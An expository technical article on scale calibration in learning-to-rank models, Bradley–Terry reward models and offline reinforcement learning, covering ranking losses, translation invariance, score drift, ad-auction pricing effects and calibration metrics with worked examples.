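# Scale calibration of learned rankers and reward models

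## Scores that give an order and scores that give an amount

Scale calibration is the agreement between a model's scores and some quantity outside the model, such as an advertisement's click rate, the grade a human judge gives a web page, or the total reward an action brings. It matters most for models trained to rank items. Such a model can rank every list correctly and still output scores that match no such quantity. If three web pages get the scores 7.1, 6.8 and 2.0, the first belongs at the top, but nobody can tell from the 7.1 whether one user in ten or one in a thousand will click on it.

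The problem is most familiar in search and advertising. *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models* (Yan, Qin et al., 2022) describes the aim as aligning a ranking model's scores with an external scale, such as a predicted click rate. Scores can also give the right order but the wrong amounts in reward models that score language models' answers, and in reinforcement learning from fixed datasets, where a model scores possible actions.

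### Learning to rank

Learning to rank is the branch of machine learning that trains a model to order a set of candidates. In web search, a fast first stage narrows millions or billions of documents to hundreds of candidates for a user's query. The ranking model then scores each candidate for that query, and the search engine sorts the candidates by score. Yan and colleagues call this score-and-sort. The candidates can also be products, videos or ads.

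The model learns from labels. Some are grades from human judges, and others come from logs, where a click counts as 1 and no click as 0. Web30K, a popular public dataset, has 31,531 queries with about 119 candidate documents each. Every document has 136 numerical features and a relevance grade from 0 to 4, and about half have grade 0.

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) divides ranking methods into the usual three families. A pointwise loss compares each score with its own label, as in regression or classification, so a pointwise model learns an amount. The complaint against this approach is that it fits exact values when the user sees only an order. Suppose two documents have grades 4 and 3. Predictions of 3.4 and 3.5 have a small squared error but put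 the documents in the wrong order, while predictions of 9 and 2 have a much larger error but get the order right.

Pairwise losses take two candidates for the same query and penalise the model when the one with the better label gets the lower score. *From Noise to Order* (2026) gives the general form of the loss as a function of the difference between the two scores. RankNet, a 2005 method that is still a standard reference, uses the logistic function, so the loss for a pair is −ln σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ is the score of the better document and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Listwise losses use all the scores in a list together. For example, the common softmax loss turns the scores into shares that add up to one and rewards the model for giving large shares to documents with high labels.

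### Measuring an order

The usual metric for graded labels is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Each document contributes a gain that grows with its grade, commonly 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1. This gain is divided by log₂(1 + position), so a good document counts for less the further down the list it is. NDCG is the sum of these discounted gains divided by the sum for the best possible order, and NDCG@10 includes only the first ten positions. For three documents with grades 2, 1 and 0, the best order has a sum of 3 + 0.63 + 0 = 3.63 and an NDCG of 1. The reverse order has a sum of 0 + 0.63 + 1.5 = 2.13 and an NDCG of about 0.59.

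For yes-or-no labels such as clicks, researchers often use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen clicked item has a higher score than a randomly chosen unclicked one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect order gives 1. Yan and colleagues compute AUC within each query of their advertising data and then average, so adding a different constant to each query's scores would not change the result. It would change an AUC computed over all queries pooled together, but adding the same constant to every score would not.

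Both metrics use the scores only for sorting. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) connects this to a gap in the research: researchers judged models by order alone, and almost none studied whether the outputs were calibrated.

Ranking losses were attractive because they could produce better rankings. On Web30K, Yan and colleagues got an NDCG@10 of 0.500 with a softmax loss and 0.457 with a pointwise loss on binary labels. The pointwise model reached 0.496 when it was trained on the full grades, so much of the first gap probably comes from the coarser labels.

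### Reward models

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Developers use it as a stand-in for human judgement, because it can score far more answers than people could read, and they train a language model to produce answers that it scores highly. People find it hard to mark answers consistently out of ten and easier to say which of two is better. The training data therefore usually consist of comparisons: two answers to the same prompt and a record of the one that a person chose. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from the results of their matches, links such choices to rewards:

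P(answer a preferred to answer b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The resulting loss is RankNet's, with prompts in place of queries and answers in place of documents. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, the difference between two rewards is the log-odds that a person will prefer one answer to the other. The level of the rewards has no meaning, because rewards of 3 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 103 and 101. Neither pair shows whether the better answer is any good.

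### Values in offline reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a learner observes a state, uses a rule called a policy to choose an action, then receives a reward and moves to a new state. A Q-function, written Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following some policy from then on, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor slightly below 1. A policy can treat Q-values like a ranker's scores and take the action with the highest value. This choice depends only on the order of the actions within a state.

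Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset of states, actions and rewards, collected by an earlier decision-maker such as a human operator or an old robot controller. Researchers call that decision-maker's way of acting the behaviour policy. The learner cannot try actions itself, so it has no direct evidence about those the behaviour policy never took, and it can greatly overestimate their values. A policy that picks the highest-valued action will then pick the overestimated ones. Many offline methods respond by lowering the values of unfamiliar actions. The resulting values can rank actions sensibly but be well below the total reward the policy actually receives. This may do little harm until online fine-tuning, when the policy starts to act in the world and keeps learning from the results.

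Unlike Bradley–Terry rewards, Q-values have a scale set by the rewards in the data. The training target for Q(s, a) is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. If the Q-values match their targets, adding a constant to all of them breaks the match whenever the discount factor is below 1. In offline training, corrections for missing data are one of the things that can shift Q-values away from this scale.

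### A worked ad auction

The first auctions for search advertising, which the company GoTo ran from 1997, ranked ads by the advertisers' bids alone. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz (2024), in *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction*, recount how Google changed this in 2002. It ranked ads by the bid multiplied by a quality score, at first simply the estimated probability of a click, and it charged each advertiser the smallest bid that would still have beaten the next ad. If ad i wins over ad j, the price per click is

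price = bid_j × probability_j / probability_i

Suppose ad A bids $1 per click and has a click probability of 0.10, while ad B bids $2 and has a click probability of 0.04. A model predicts these probabilities correctly except that it adds 2 to each ad's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Ad A still has the higher predicted click probability, so any metric that depends only on the order of predicted click probabilities is unchanged.

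| | Ad A | Ad B | Winner and price per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | $1 × 0.10 = $0.10 | $2 × 0.04 = $0.08 | A, $0.80 |
| Log-odds raised by 2 | $1 × 0.4509 = $0.4509 | $2 × 0.2354 = $0.4708 | B, about $1.92 |

The wrong ad, B, wins the slot. With the true probabilities, it would have had to bid more than $2.50 to win. Over a thousand displays, B brings about 40 clicks and $77 in payments, whereas A would have brought about 100 clicks and $80. The platform loses little revenue in this case, but its forecast of about 235 clicks and $451, based on the inflated probabilities, is far too high. If the bids reflect what a click is worth to each advertiser, the thousand displays create $80 of value instead of $100.

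The winner changes because adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the two probabilities by different factors, about 4.5 for A and 5.9 for B. If the factors had been the same, they would have cancelled out of the ranking and the price, and only the forecast would have been wrong. In this example, the winner changes once the shift passes ln 6, or about 1.79, and errors of that size arise easily. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) names the training loss and the sampling of training data as common causes of miscalibrated scores. Keeping only one in ten of the unclicked examples to save computing time raises the odds of a click in the data tenfold, which adds about 2.3 to the log-odds.

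Much smaller errors can also distort prices in a close auction, even when the click-rate estimates are right on average for every ad. Suzumura and Abe (2022), in *An Analysis of Selection Bias Issue for Online Advertising*, simulated two ads with equal bids of 1 and made an unbiased estimate of each click rate from a limited number of displays. When both true rates were 0.05, the correct price was 1, but the average price over 20,000 trials was 0.934 with 5,000 displays per ad and 0.966 with 20,000 displays. The price was too low because an ad with an overestimated click rate is more likely to win, and the price is divided by the winner's estimated rate. The discount almost disappeared when the true rates were 0.05 and 0.04, because estimation errors then seldom decided the winner.

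Real auctions use more than the expected click rate to score an ad. Google's help page for advertisers, *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, also lists the ad's relevance, the quality of its landing page and the context of the search. Some auctions have switched to first-price rules, under which the winner pays its own bid, so the click estimate no longer affects the price but still helps decide the winner. *An Audio-centric Multi-task Learning Framework for Streaming Ads Targeting on Spotify* (2025) lists the same kinds of damage from miscalibration in Spotify's ad auction: a worse order of ads, lost revenue and wrong prices.

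### Other uses that need an amount

A threshold is the simplest case where the amount matters. In Google's simplified example, five ads have Ad Ranks (the combined scores that decide placement) of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and an ad needs at least 40 to appear above the search results, so two ads qualify. Adding 15 to every score leaves the order unchanged but lets a third ad qualify. If scores run higher for one group of users than for another, a threshold that suits the first group also fails for the second. *CaliCausalRank* (Xing, Wang and Wang, 2026) cites this inconsistency across segments of traffic as a central difficulty for ad ranking in production.

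Comparing scores across queries raises the same issue. A search engine may need to check whether the best result for a query is good enough to show, and a developer may use a reward model to find the prompts that their language model answers badly. Both uses require a score to mean the same thing in every list. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this requirement for click predictions: of 100 items with a score of 0.8, about 80 should turn out positive, whichever lists they came from.

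Systems also add scores together. *MLPlatt* (2026) mentions combining signals from several stages of a search system and mixing ads with ordinary results, where the platform has to trade revenue against the user's experience. In a sum, the unit of each score matters more than its zero point. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 0.9 and 0.6 for helpfulness, and another scores them 0.5 and 0.7 for safety. The first answer has the higher total, 1.4 to 1.3. If the safety model had learned the same preferences on a scale ten times as wide, the second answer would have the higher total, 7.6 to 5.9, even though each model would still rank every pair of answers the same way.

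Finally, training may have to continue from a value that a model has already learned. Suppose an offline method has found a policy with an average return of 60, but its Q-function estimates that return at 10. When online fine-tuning begins, the first unfamiliar action that returns 30 appears three times as good as the current policy, so the learner moves towards it and its return falls by half.

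## What scale calibration requires, and why ranking losses do not provide it

Each of these uses needs a way to turn a score into an amount. Yan and colleagues define scale calibration by the existence of such a conversion. A model's scores are scale-calibrated if there is one monotonic function f such that, for every candidate i of every query,

f(sᵢ) = E[Yᵢ | the query and all its candidates]

Here sᵢ is the candidate's score and Yᵢ is its label. The right-hand side is the expected label, the average label the candidate would get if the same query returned the same list many times. When the labels are clicks, this is the click probability. The function can change the scores' values but must preserve their order, and it must be the same for every query.

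### One conversion for every query

If a query has two results with click probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, scores of 0.6 and 0.3 need no conversion, and scores of 60 and 30 only need dividing by 100. Scores of 3 and 2 are also acceptable, provided that scores increase with click probability across all queries. A result from any query with a click probability of 0.4 would then need a score between 2 and 3.

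The definition therefore concerns the order of results from all queries combined in one list. A suitable f exists if sorting that list by score also sorts it by click probability, and if results with the same score have the same click probability. Finding f is a separate task and may require more data.

*Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) uses an older and weaker statistical condition, under which the average label of all items with the same prediction should equal that prediction. A model that predicts 0.45 for both results in the example meets this condition, because together they get clicks 45% of the time. It does not meet Yan and colleagues' definition, because no function can turn 0.45 into both 0.6 and 0.3.

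The weaker, statistical condition does not guarantee good ranking. Menon and colleagues prove that a model's predictions equal the true probabilities if they meet this condition and also have the highest possible AUC. A ranker with the highest possible AUC outputs some strictly increasing function c of the true probability p. Among the items with output c(p), the fraction with a positive label is p, and the statistical condition requires this fraction to equal the output. Hence c(p) = p. The AUC here covers all items in one pool, so it measures the same mixed order that Yan and colleagues' definition depends on.

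### Losses that fix the level of the scores

Yan and colleagues call a loss scale-calibrated if the scores that minimise it are scale-calibrated. Two common pointwise losses qualify. For one query, squared error is

½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − sᵢ)²

If the same result appears many times with varying labels, the sum is smallest when its score equals the average label. No conversion is necessary. For labels of 0 and 1, the log loss is

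−Σᵢ [yᵢ ln σ(sᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − σ(sᵢ))]

The slope of this loss with respect to sᵢ is σ(sᵢ) − yᵢ. Over many appearances, the slopes sum to zero when σ(sᵢ) equals the fraction of appearances that led to a click, so f is the logistic function σ. In the example, the expected loss is lowest at scores of 0.405 and −0.847, the log-odds of 0.6 and 0.3. Raising both scores by 1 would preserve their order but increase the expected loss from 1.284 to 1.508, so minimizing this loss fixes the level of the scores.

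Not every pointwise loss has this property. The hinge loss, used to train support vector machines, is pointwise, but Menon and colleagues note that its scores do not yield meaningful probabilities. The hinge loss is smallest at a score of −1 for every item whose click probability is below one half, so items with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 would get the same score.

Yan and colleagues' definition of a calibrated loss covers only the loss's ideal minimum, which a trained model may not reach. Menon and colleagues point out that logistic regression can give biased probabilities when its assumed formula is wrong or there is little data, and that rare events make the bias worse.

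### Losses that fix only differences

The popular ranking losses have no such hold on the level. RankNet sums its pairwise loss over all pairs in which document i has the better label:

−Σ ln σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), over pairs with yᵢ > yⱼ

The softmax loss appears at first to use the scores themselves, but dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(sᵢ) leaves only differences:

−Σᵢ yᵢ ln [exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)] = Σᵢ yᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)

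ApproxNDCG is a smooth imitation of NDCG that a network can train on directly. It replaces the position of document i with an estimate rᵢ:

−(1 / ideal DCG) × Σᵢ (2^yᵢ − 1) / log₂(1 + rᵢ), where rᵢ = ½ + Σⱼ σ(β(sⱼ − sᵢ))

NDCG is DCG divided by the "ideal DCG". Each document with a much higher score than document i adds almost 1 to i's estimated position rᵢ, each with a much lower score adds almost 0, and i itself adds ½. A document that scores far above all others has an estimated position of about 1. The constant β controls how sharply the estimate changes with differences in score.

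All three formulas contain the scores only as differences, sⱼ − sᵢ or sᵢ − sⱼ, so adding the same constant to every score in the list doesn't change the loss. Yan and colleagues call such a loss translation-invariant. *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, describes this property as a difficulty when training a new ranker on a finished ranker's scores. The level of those scores is arbitrary, so the method first transforms them with an intercept and a slope.

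The table gives the scores that minimise each expected loss in the example, assuming that clicks on the two results are independent.

| Loss | Best scores for click probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.6 and 0.3 |
| Log loss | 0.405 and −0.847 |
| RankNet | any two scores 1.253 apart |
| Softmax | any two scores 0.693 apart |
| ApproxNDCG | no finite scores |

The expected softmax loss is −0.6 ln p₁ − 0.3 ln p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two results' shares. It is smallest when the shares are two thirds and one third, the same proportion as the click probabilities. This requires exp(s₁ − s₂) = 2, or a score difference of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Any two scores with this difference are optimal, such as 0.693 and 0 or 5.693 and 5.

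RankNet learns only from the cases in which exactly one of the two results gets a click. The better result alone is clicked with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the other alone with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The score difference that minimizes the expected loss is therefore ln(0.42 / 0.12) ≈ 1.253, which is also the difference between the two results' log-odds of a click. With ApproxNDCG, once the better result is ahead, the expected loss keeps falling as its lead grows, so the loss does not determine even the difference between the scores.

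None of these differences shows how often people click. For softmax, 0.693 fits click probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03 just as well. For RankNet, 1.253 fits 0.3 and 0.109 just as well. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* shows that, at the minimum of the softmax loss, each score equals the logarithm of the result's share of the list's total click probability, plus an unknown constant that affects neither the loss nor its gradients. In experiments in *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (2024), RankNet and ListNet, which uses a softmax loss, ranked better than a pointwise model but were "completely uncalibrated".

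### Which shifts a conversion can absorb

Yan and colleagues claim in their Proposition 4 that a loss invariant to a transformation of the scores cannot be scale-calibrated. They prove this by contradiction. Suppose that the scores s minimise the loss and that a one-to-one function f converts them into expected labels. The shifted scores s + w give the same loss, so they minimise it too, and f must convert them into the same expected labels. But because f is one-to-one, it cannot have the same value at s and s + w unless w is zero.

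This proof wrongly uses the same f for both sets of scores, when the definition only requires each model to have some f. If f(x) works for the original scores, f(x − w) works for the shifted ones and is also monotonic. For example, a model that scored every result of every query as ln p + 5, where p is the click probability, would be scale-calibrated with f(x) = exp(x − 5).

Menon and Williamson (2016), in *Bipartite Ranking*, use the same substitution, and one of their results contradicts the proposition taken literally. They study a single pool of items, where the loss compares positive items with negative ones from anywhere in the pool. The scores that minimise the pairwise logistic loss are then the true log-odds plus any constant. This loss is translation-invariant, but every minimising score is an increasing function of the true probability.

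The conclusion still holds for the usual ranking losses because they compare results only within a query, so each query's scores can be shifted by a different constant. Suppose a model gives the example's two results scores of 2 and 1, and gives scores of 12 and 11 to another query's results, which have the same click probabilities. A translation-invariant loss is the same for both queries. But f would have to map 2 to 0.6 and 11 to 0.3, which no increasing function can do.

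The increasing function with the smallest squared error would convert the scores 1, 2, 11 and 12 into 0.3, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.6. These outputs meet the weaker statistical condition, since results with a prediction of 0.45 get clicks 45% of the time on average. But two of the four predictions are wrong by 0.15, and a good result for one query gets the same prediction as a poor result for the other.

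The proposition should therefore say that a loss cannot guarantee scale calibration if adding a different constant to each query's scores leaves the loss unchanged. *CompSkill* (2026), which is about retrieving skills for a given task, proves that its ranking loss has this invariance, with tasks in place of queries. The broader explanation is still used. *Explain then Rank* (2024), for example, attributes the lack of scale calibration in pairwise and listwise losses for text rankers simply to their translation invariance.

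A trained network's shifts may differ less between queries than the loss allows, because all queries share the network's weights. Any input that is the same for a whole list, such as the words of the query, can raise or lower all of the list's scores equally, and the loss neither penalizes nor rewards this. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, a single conversion fitted after training removed most of a softmax model's calibration error on two public datasets, which suggests that much of the shift was shared across queries.

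In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare documents within each query, then fitted Bradley–Terry scores to each query separately. Because nothing tied the queries together, each query's scores had an arbitrary level, and the same gap in scores could mean a large difference in relevance on one query and a small one on another.

To put the queries on one scale, Schmidt and colleagues asked the language model the same five yes-or-no questions about every document, such as whether it directly answers the query. They used the answers to estimate an offset and a stretching factor for each query. The stretching factor ranged from 0.86 at the 5th percentile of queries to 2.72 at the 95th. When they predicted the answers from the uncorrected scores, the probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.371 on average. The corrections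 reduced this gap to 0.017. Human grades are a harder test, because the corrections come from the language model's own answers. Against 7,080 human grades, the average gap was 0.054, still far below the uncorrected figure.

### Scores that drift during training

The free level can also cause problems during training. Yan and colleagues state in Proposition 6 that, under continued training with a translation-invariant loss, the absolute values of the scores grow without limit, which they call training instability. This matters most in systems that never stop training, such as an ad ranker that learns from new clicks every day.

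To illustrate this, they trained networks on Istella for about 100,000 steps with each of the three ranking losses. Istella is a public dataset of 33,018 search queries with about 316 documents each. The average score kept moving up or down with all three losses. It is plotted in units of 10 for RankNet, 1,000 for softmax and 10,000 for ApproxNDCG, but in units of only 1 for a modified softmax loss that includes a reference item with a fixed score.

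Computers store numbers with limited precision, so when scores are very high, rounding can erase the differences that determine the ranking. Around 10,000, neighbouring values in the standard 16-bit format are 8 apart, so two scores that should differ by 0.693 would usually be rounded to the same value. In the 32-bit format, the spacing at that level is a harmless 0.001 or so, but it reaches 1 once scores pass about 8.4 million.

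The proof of Proposition 6 is a heuristic argument in four steps:

1. If every training step used all the queries, the gradient would shrink to zero near the best parameters and the scores would stop moving.
2. Real training uses a small batch of queries at each step. Close to the optimum, one full pass through the data should leave the total loss unchanged, but individual scores may still move.
3. A deep network is nonlinear, so the effect of a parameter change on the scores differs from step to step. The movements caused by different batches need not cancel.
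4. The remaining movement must be one that does not change the loss. A uniform shift of all scores is always such a movement, so the scores can keep shifting in one direction at a constant rate.

This shows that drift does not increase the loss, but not that drift must happen. The uniform shift in the last step could be zero, or it could change direction from one pass to the next. Yan and colleagues argue only that the speed of the drift depends on the curvature of the model near the optimum and is not zero in general. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives*, which shares several authors with their paper, says more cautiously that the scores "may diverge".

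*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) also supports the caution. It shows that when adding the same constant to a group of a network's parameters leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient has no component in that direction. Invariance alone therefore does not push the sum of those parameters up or down. With infinitely small training steps, the sum keeps its starting value, although laws of this kind can break down in realistic training.

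The same is true of a ranker's final bias, the number that the network adds to every score. Its gradient is the sum of the loss's slopes with respect to all the scores. For a translation-invariant loss, this sum is zero in every list, so ordinary gradient steps of any size leave the bias unchanged. Drift therefore has to come from the other weights. Training changes them to improve the differences between documents, which also moves the average score, and nothing in the loss corrects that movement. The proposition is thus a plausible account of what usually happens in deep rankers, and the Istella plot is consistent with it, but it need not hold for every model.

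A related problem occurs in large language models, which end in a softmax over their vocabulary. The inputs to this softmax, called logits, can grow so large that training becomes unstable. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) lists two existing remedies: weight decay, which limits large weights in general, and z-loss, an added penalty on diverging logits. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes a newer remedy called μ-centering. Each vocabulary item has an output vector, and after every training step the method subtracts the average of these vectors from each of them, which keeps the mean logit at zero.

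Holding the average score of every list at zero would also stop a ranker's scores from drifting, but it would not calibrate them. With a softmax loss, a list of two results with click probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 would get scores of 0.347 and −0.347, and so would a list with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03. Yan and colleagues note that diverging scores are always uncalibrated, but that preventing divergence does not guarantee calibration.

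They also tested L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the network's weights. They report, without giving figures, that it does not calibrate the scores on its own and can harm the ranking. Both findings make sense. The penalty favours small weights whatever the click rates are, so it does not tie the scores to those rates. It also shrinks the differences between scores, which the ranking depends on, along with their level.

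Fitting a conversion after training does not stop the drift either, because the conversion is only right for the scores it was fitted to. For the model whose scores equal ln p + 5, the conversion f(x) = exp(x − 5) recovers the click probability p. If further training raises every score by 0.5, the ranking and the loss stay the same, but the predicted click probability of the better result rises from 0.6 to 0.99.

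## How scale calibration differs from uncertainty calibration, and how each is measured

Outside ranking research, calibration usually means uncertainty calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Sahoo (2026) gives the standard example in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*: a model that is 80% confident should be correct about 80% of the time. Scale calibration concerns predicted amounts, so answers with a predicted rating of 4 should get an average rating of 4, whether or not the model also reports how sure it is.

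Yan and colleagues warn against confusing scale calibration with uncertainty calibration, which they describe as a separate field whose methods produce confidence intervals. In *Cal-DPO*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction for language models. They say earlier work aligned a model's confidence in its responses with the chance that the responses were correct, whereas they aim to match the implicit reward to a ground-truth reward. The implicit reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the probability from the fixed reference model that training started from.

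Xiao and colleagues call the implicit reward scale-calibrated if it equals the true reward divided by a constant β for every prompt and answer in the data. This definition is stricter than Yan and colleagues', which allows any increasing conversion. Xiao and colleagues allow only multiplication by β, which developers choose before training, so an implicit reward that is too high by 1 everywhere is not scale-calibrated.

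### Correct confidence at an arbitrary level

Suppose a reward model gives two answers rewards of 2.1 and 1.0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 1.1 means a person will prefer the first answer with probability 0.75. If people choose the first answer in 75% of such comparisons, the model's confidence is right. Rewards of 7.1 and 6.0 would give the same probability, so data on human choices cannot show which pair of rewards is right.

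*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single reward is not the probability that an answer is correct. A developer who wants to block answers below some level of safety therefore needs a further calibration step.

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for models that are too confident or not confident enough, does not provide that step. It divides a model's log-odds by a positive constant T, which developers choose on held-out data, usually by minimising the log loss. For a reward model, the log-odds are the gap between two rewards:

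P(answer a preferred to answer b) = σ((r_a − r_b) / T)

If a reward gap of 2.2 predicts a probability of 0.90 but people agree only 75% of the time, dividing the rewards by a temperature of T = 2 reduces the gap to 1.1 and the probability to 0.75. Rewards of 3.2 and 1.0 become 1.6 and 0.5, while rewards of 8.2 and 6.0 become 4.1 and 3.0. Both pairs now have the correct gap, but their levels are as arbitrary as before. Platt scaling, which fits an intercept as well as a slope, would not fix the levels either, because an intercept added to both rewards cancels in the difference.

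*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) effectively applies temperature scaling to a language model that scores pairs of answers. It multiplies the gap between the two scores by a constant fitted to human choices, which is equivalent to dividing the gap by a temperature T. The fit leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, because a tie favours neither answer.

### Correct amounts without a measure of error

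A model can also be scale-calibrated without indicating how much raters disagree. Suppose it predicts a rating of 3 for two answers. Every rater gives the first answer a 3, while half the raters give the second answer a 1 and the other half give it a 5. Both predictions equal the expected rating, so the model is scale-calibrated on these answers, even though its identical predictions don't distinguish agreement on the first from disagreement on the second.

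A single score, however accurate, does not measure the spread in the outcomes or how little the model knows about the kind of answer being scored. Researchers call the spread aleatoric uncertainty and the model's lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty.

Correct ratings can produce wrong preference probabilities. If two answers have expected ratings of 4 and 3, applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the ratings gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers the first. But if every rater gives the first answer a 4 and the second a 3, they all prefer the first, so the probability should be 1. The formula is wrong here because it treats a difference of one rating point as a difference of one in log-odds.

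When the true rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, accurate rewards guarantee accurate probabilities. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a small average squared error in the rewards limits the average error in the preference probabilities. This holds because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds 0.25. If both rewards are within 0.2 of their true values, their difference is off by at most 0.4 and the probability by at most 0.1. Accurate probabilities don't guarantee accurate rewards, since adding 5 to every reward makes the rewards wrong without changing the probabilities.

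### When the score is itself a probability

The two kinds of calibration coincide when the score is the probability of a yes-or-no event outside the model. A predicted click rate of 0.04 is both an amount that an ad auction can multiply by a bid and a degree of confidence that the user will click. If users click on 4% of the ads with this prediction, it is calibrated in both senses. Ranking researchers can therefore borrow metrics from the literature on uncertainty.

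Uncertainty calibration overlaps with the weaker, statistical condition from the previous section, not with Yan and colleagues' stricter definition. Even a correct estimate of 0.04 leaves out epistemic uncertainty, because it could be based on 50 displays or 50 million.

Preference probabilities can be checked for calibration in the same way as click rates, because the choice between two answers is a yes-or-no event. The Bradley–Terry reward for a single answer does not correspond to any such event.

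### The metrics

The most common metric is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins of similar values and compares the average prediction in each bin with the average outcome:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |average outcome in bin m − average prediction in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number, and the sum is over all bins. Maximum calibration error takes the largest gap in any bin instead of the weighted average. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average outcome against its average prediction, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

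Yan and colleagues compute a metric they call empirical calibration error separately for each query, then average it over queries. For each query, they convert the scores, sort the documents by predicted value, divide them into ten bins of about equal size and calculate the error. The same formula works for relevance grades from 0 to 4, but the error is then in grade points and cannot be compared with an error for clicks.

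The observed-to-expected ratio divides the total number of clicks by the sum of the predicted probabilities. Advertising papers often use the inverse. Field-level error is like ECE, but it groups examples by a feature, such as the user's device or the advertiser, instead of by predicted probability. Some versions divide each group's error by the group's average outcome, so an error of 0.01 counts more in groups where clicks are rare.

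Squared error and log loss are training losses that can also measure calibration on test data. They need no bins, but they also fall when a model gets better at discrimination, the ability to give different predictions to items with different click rates.

The following table shows all six metrics for the previous section's example, in which two queries each have two results. For each query, users click one result 60% of the time and the other 30%. One query comes only from phones and the other only from desktop computers. Each query has so many displays that random variation in the click rates can be ignored, and results with the same prediction share a bin.

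| Model | Predictions (phone; desktop) | Observed / expected | ECE | Per-query ECE | Field error by device | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.60, 0.30; 0.60, 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.642 |
| Same for all | 0.45, 0.45; 0.45, 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.688 |
| Shifted by query | 0.45, 0.30; 0.60, 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.236 | 0.665 |
| Too extreme | 0.80, 0.10; 0.80, 0.10 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.265 | 0.771 |
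| 20% too high | 0.72, 0.36; 0.72, 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.234 | 0.663 |

The model that predicts 0.45 for everything passes all four calibration tests, although it cannot rank results. Only its squared error and log loss are worse than the exact model's. The model whose predictions are 20% too high has an ECE of 0.09, but it scores better than the constant model on both losses because it separates good results from poor ones.

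The squared error divides into parts. Predicting the overall average of 0.45 for every result gives an error of 0.2475. Separating results with click rates of 0.6 and 0.3 lowers it by 0.0225, to the exact model's 0.225. In the predictions that are 20% too high, miscalibration adds 0.009, which brings the error to 0.234. Because the loss combines these effects, a lower loss does not by itself show that a model is better calibrated. Yan and colleagues treat squared error and log loss as calibration metrics on their public datasets, but they also report ECE.

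### Errors that cancel

The observed-to-expected ratio is the easiest metric to satisfy because overestimates in one place can cancel underestimates in another. Four of the five models in the table have a perfect ratio. The ordinary ECE misses the errors of the model with shifted queries because that model's two predictions of 0.45 are right on average. Computing the error separately for each query or device detects the shift, but grouping by device misses the errors of the model with extreme predictions, which on each device is 0.2 too high for one result and 0.2 too low for the other.

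*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same effect with weather forecasts. One forecast gives sun, rain and snow probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days with the first forecast and 40% of the days with the second. If the two forecasts are equally common, it rains on 30% of days overall, so the 0.3 rain probability appears calibrated even though it is wrong for both forecasts.

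Errors can cancel in a similar way in rankings. Suppose all six orders of three items are equally likely, but a model gives one order and its reverse a probability of 1/3 each and the other four orders 1/12 each. For any two items, the model then correctly gives each a probability of 1/2 of ranking above the other, even though its probabilities for complete rankings are wrong.

Yan and colleagues used a coarse measure of this kind in their test on Google's search ads. They compared each model's average predicted click rate with that of the production model. A difference of 0.0% means that the two averages agree, but both could still differ from the actual click rate, and errors on different ads or queries could cancel out in the averages.

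Smaller groups keep errors from cancelling out, but they also add random error. Web30K has about 119 documents per query, so each of ten bins holds about 12. If every document in a bin had a true probability of 0.5 of being relevant and the labels were independent, the observed fraction would differ from 0.5 by about 0.11 on average. Even a perfect model would therefore have a per-query ECE well above zero. Yan and colleagues' lowest ECE for yes-or-no labels on Web30K was 0.114, so much of it could be noise.

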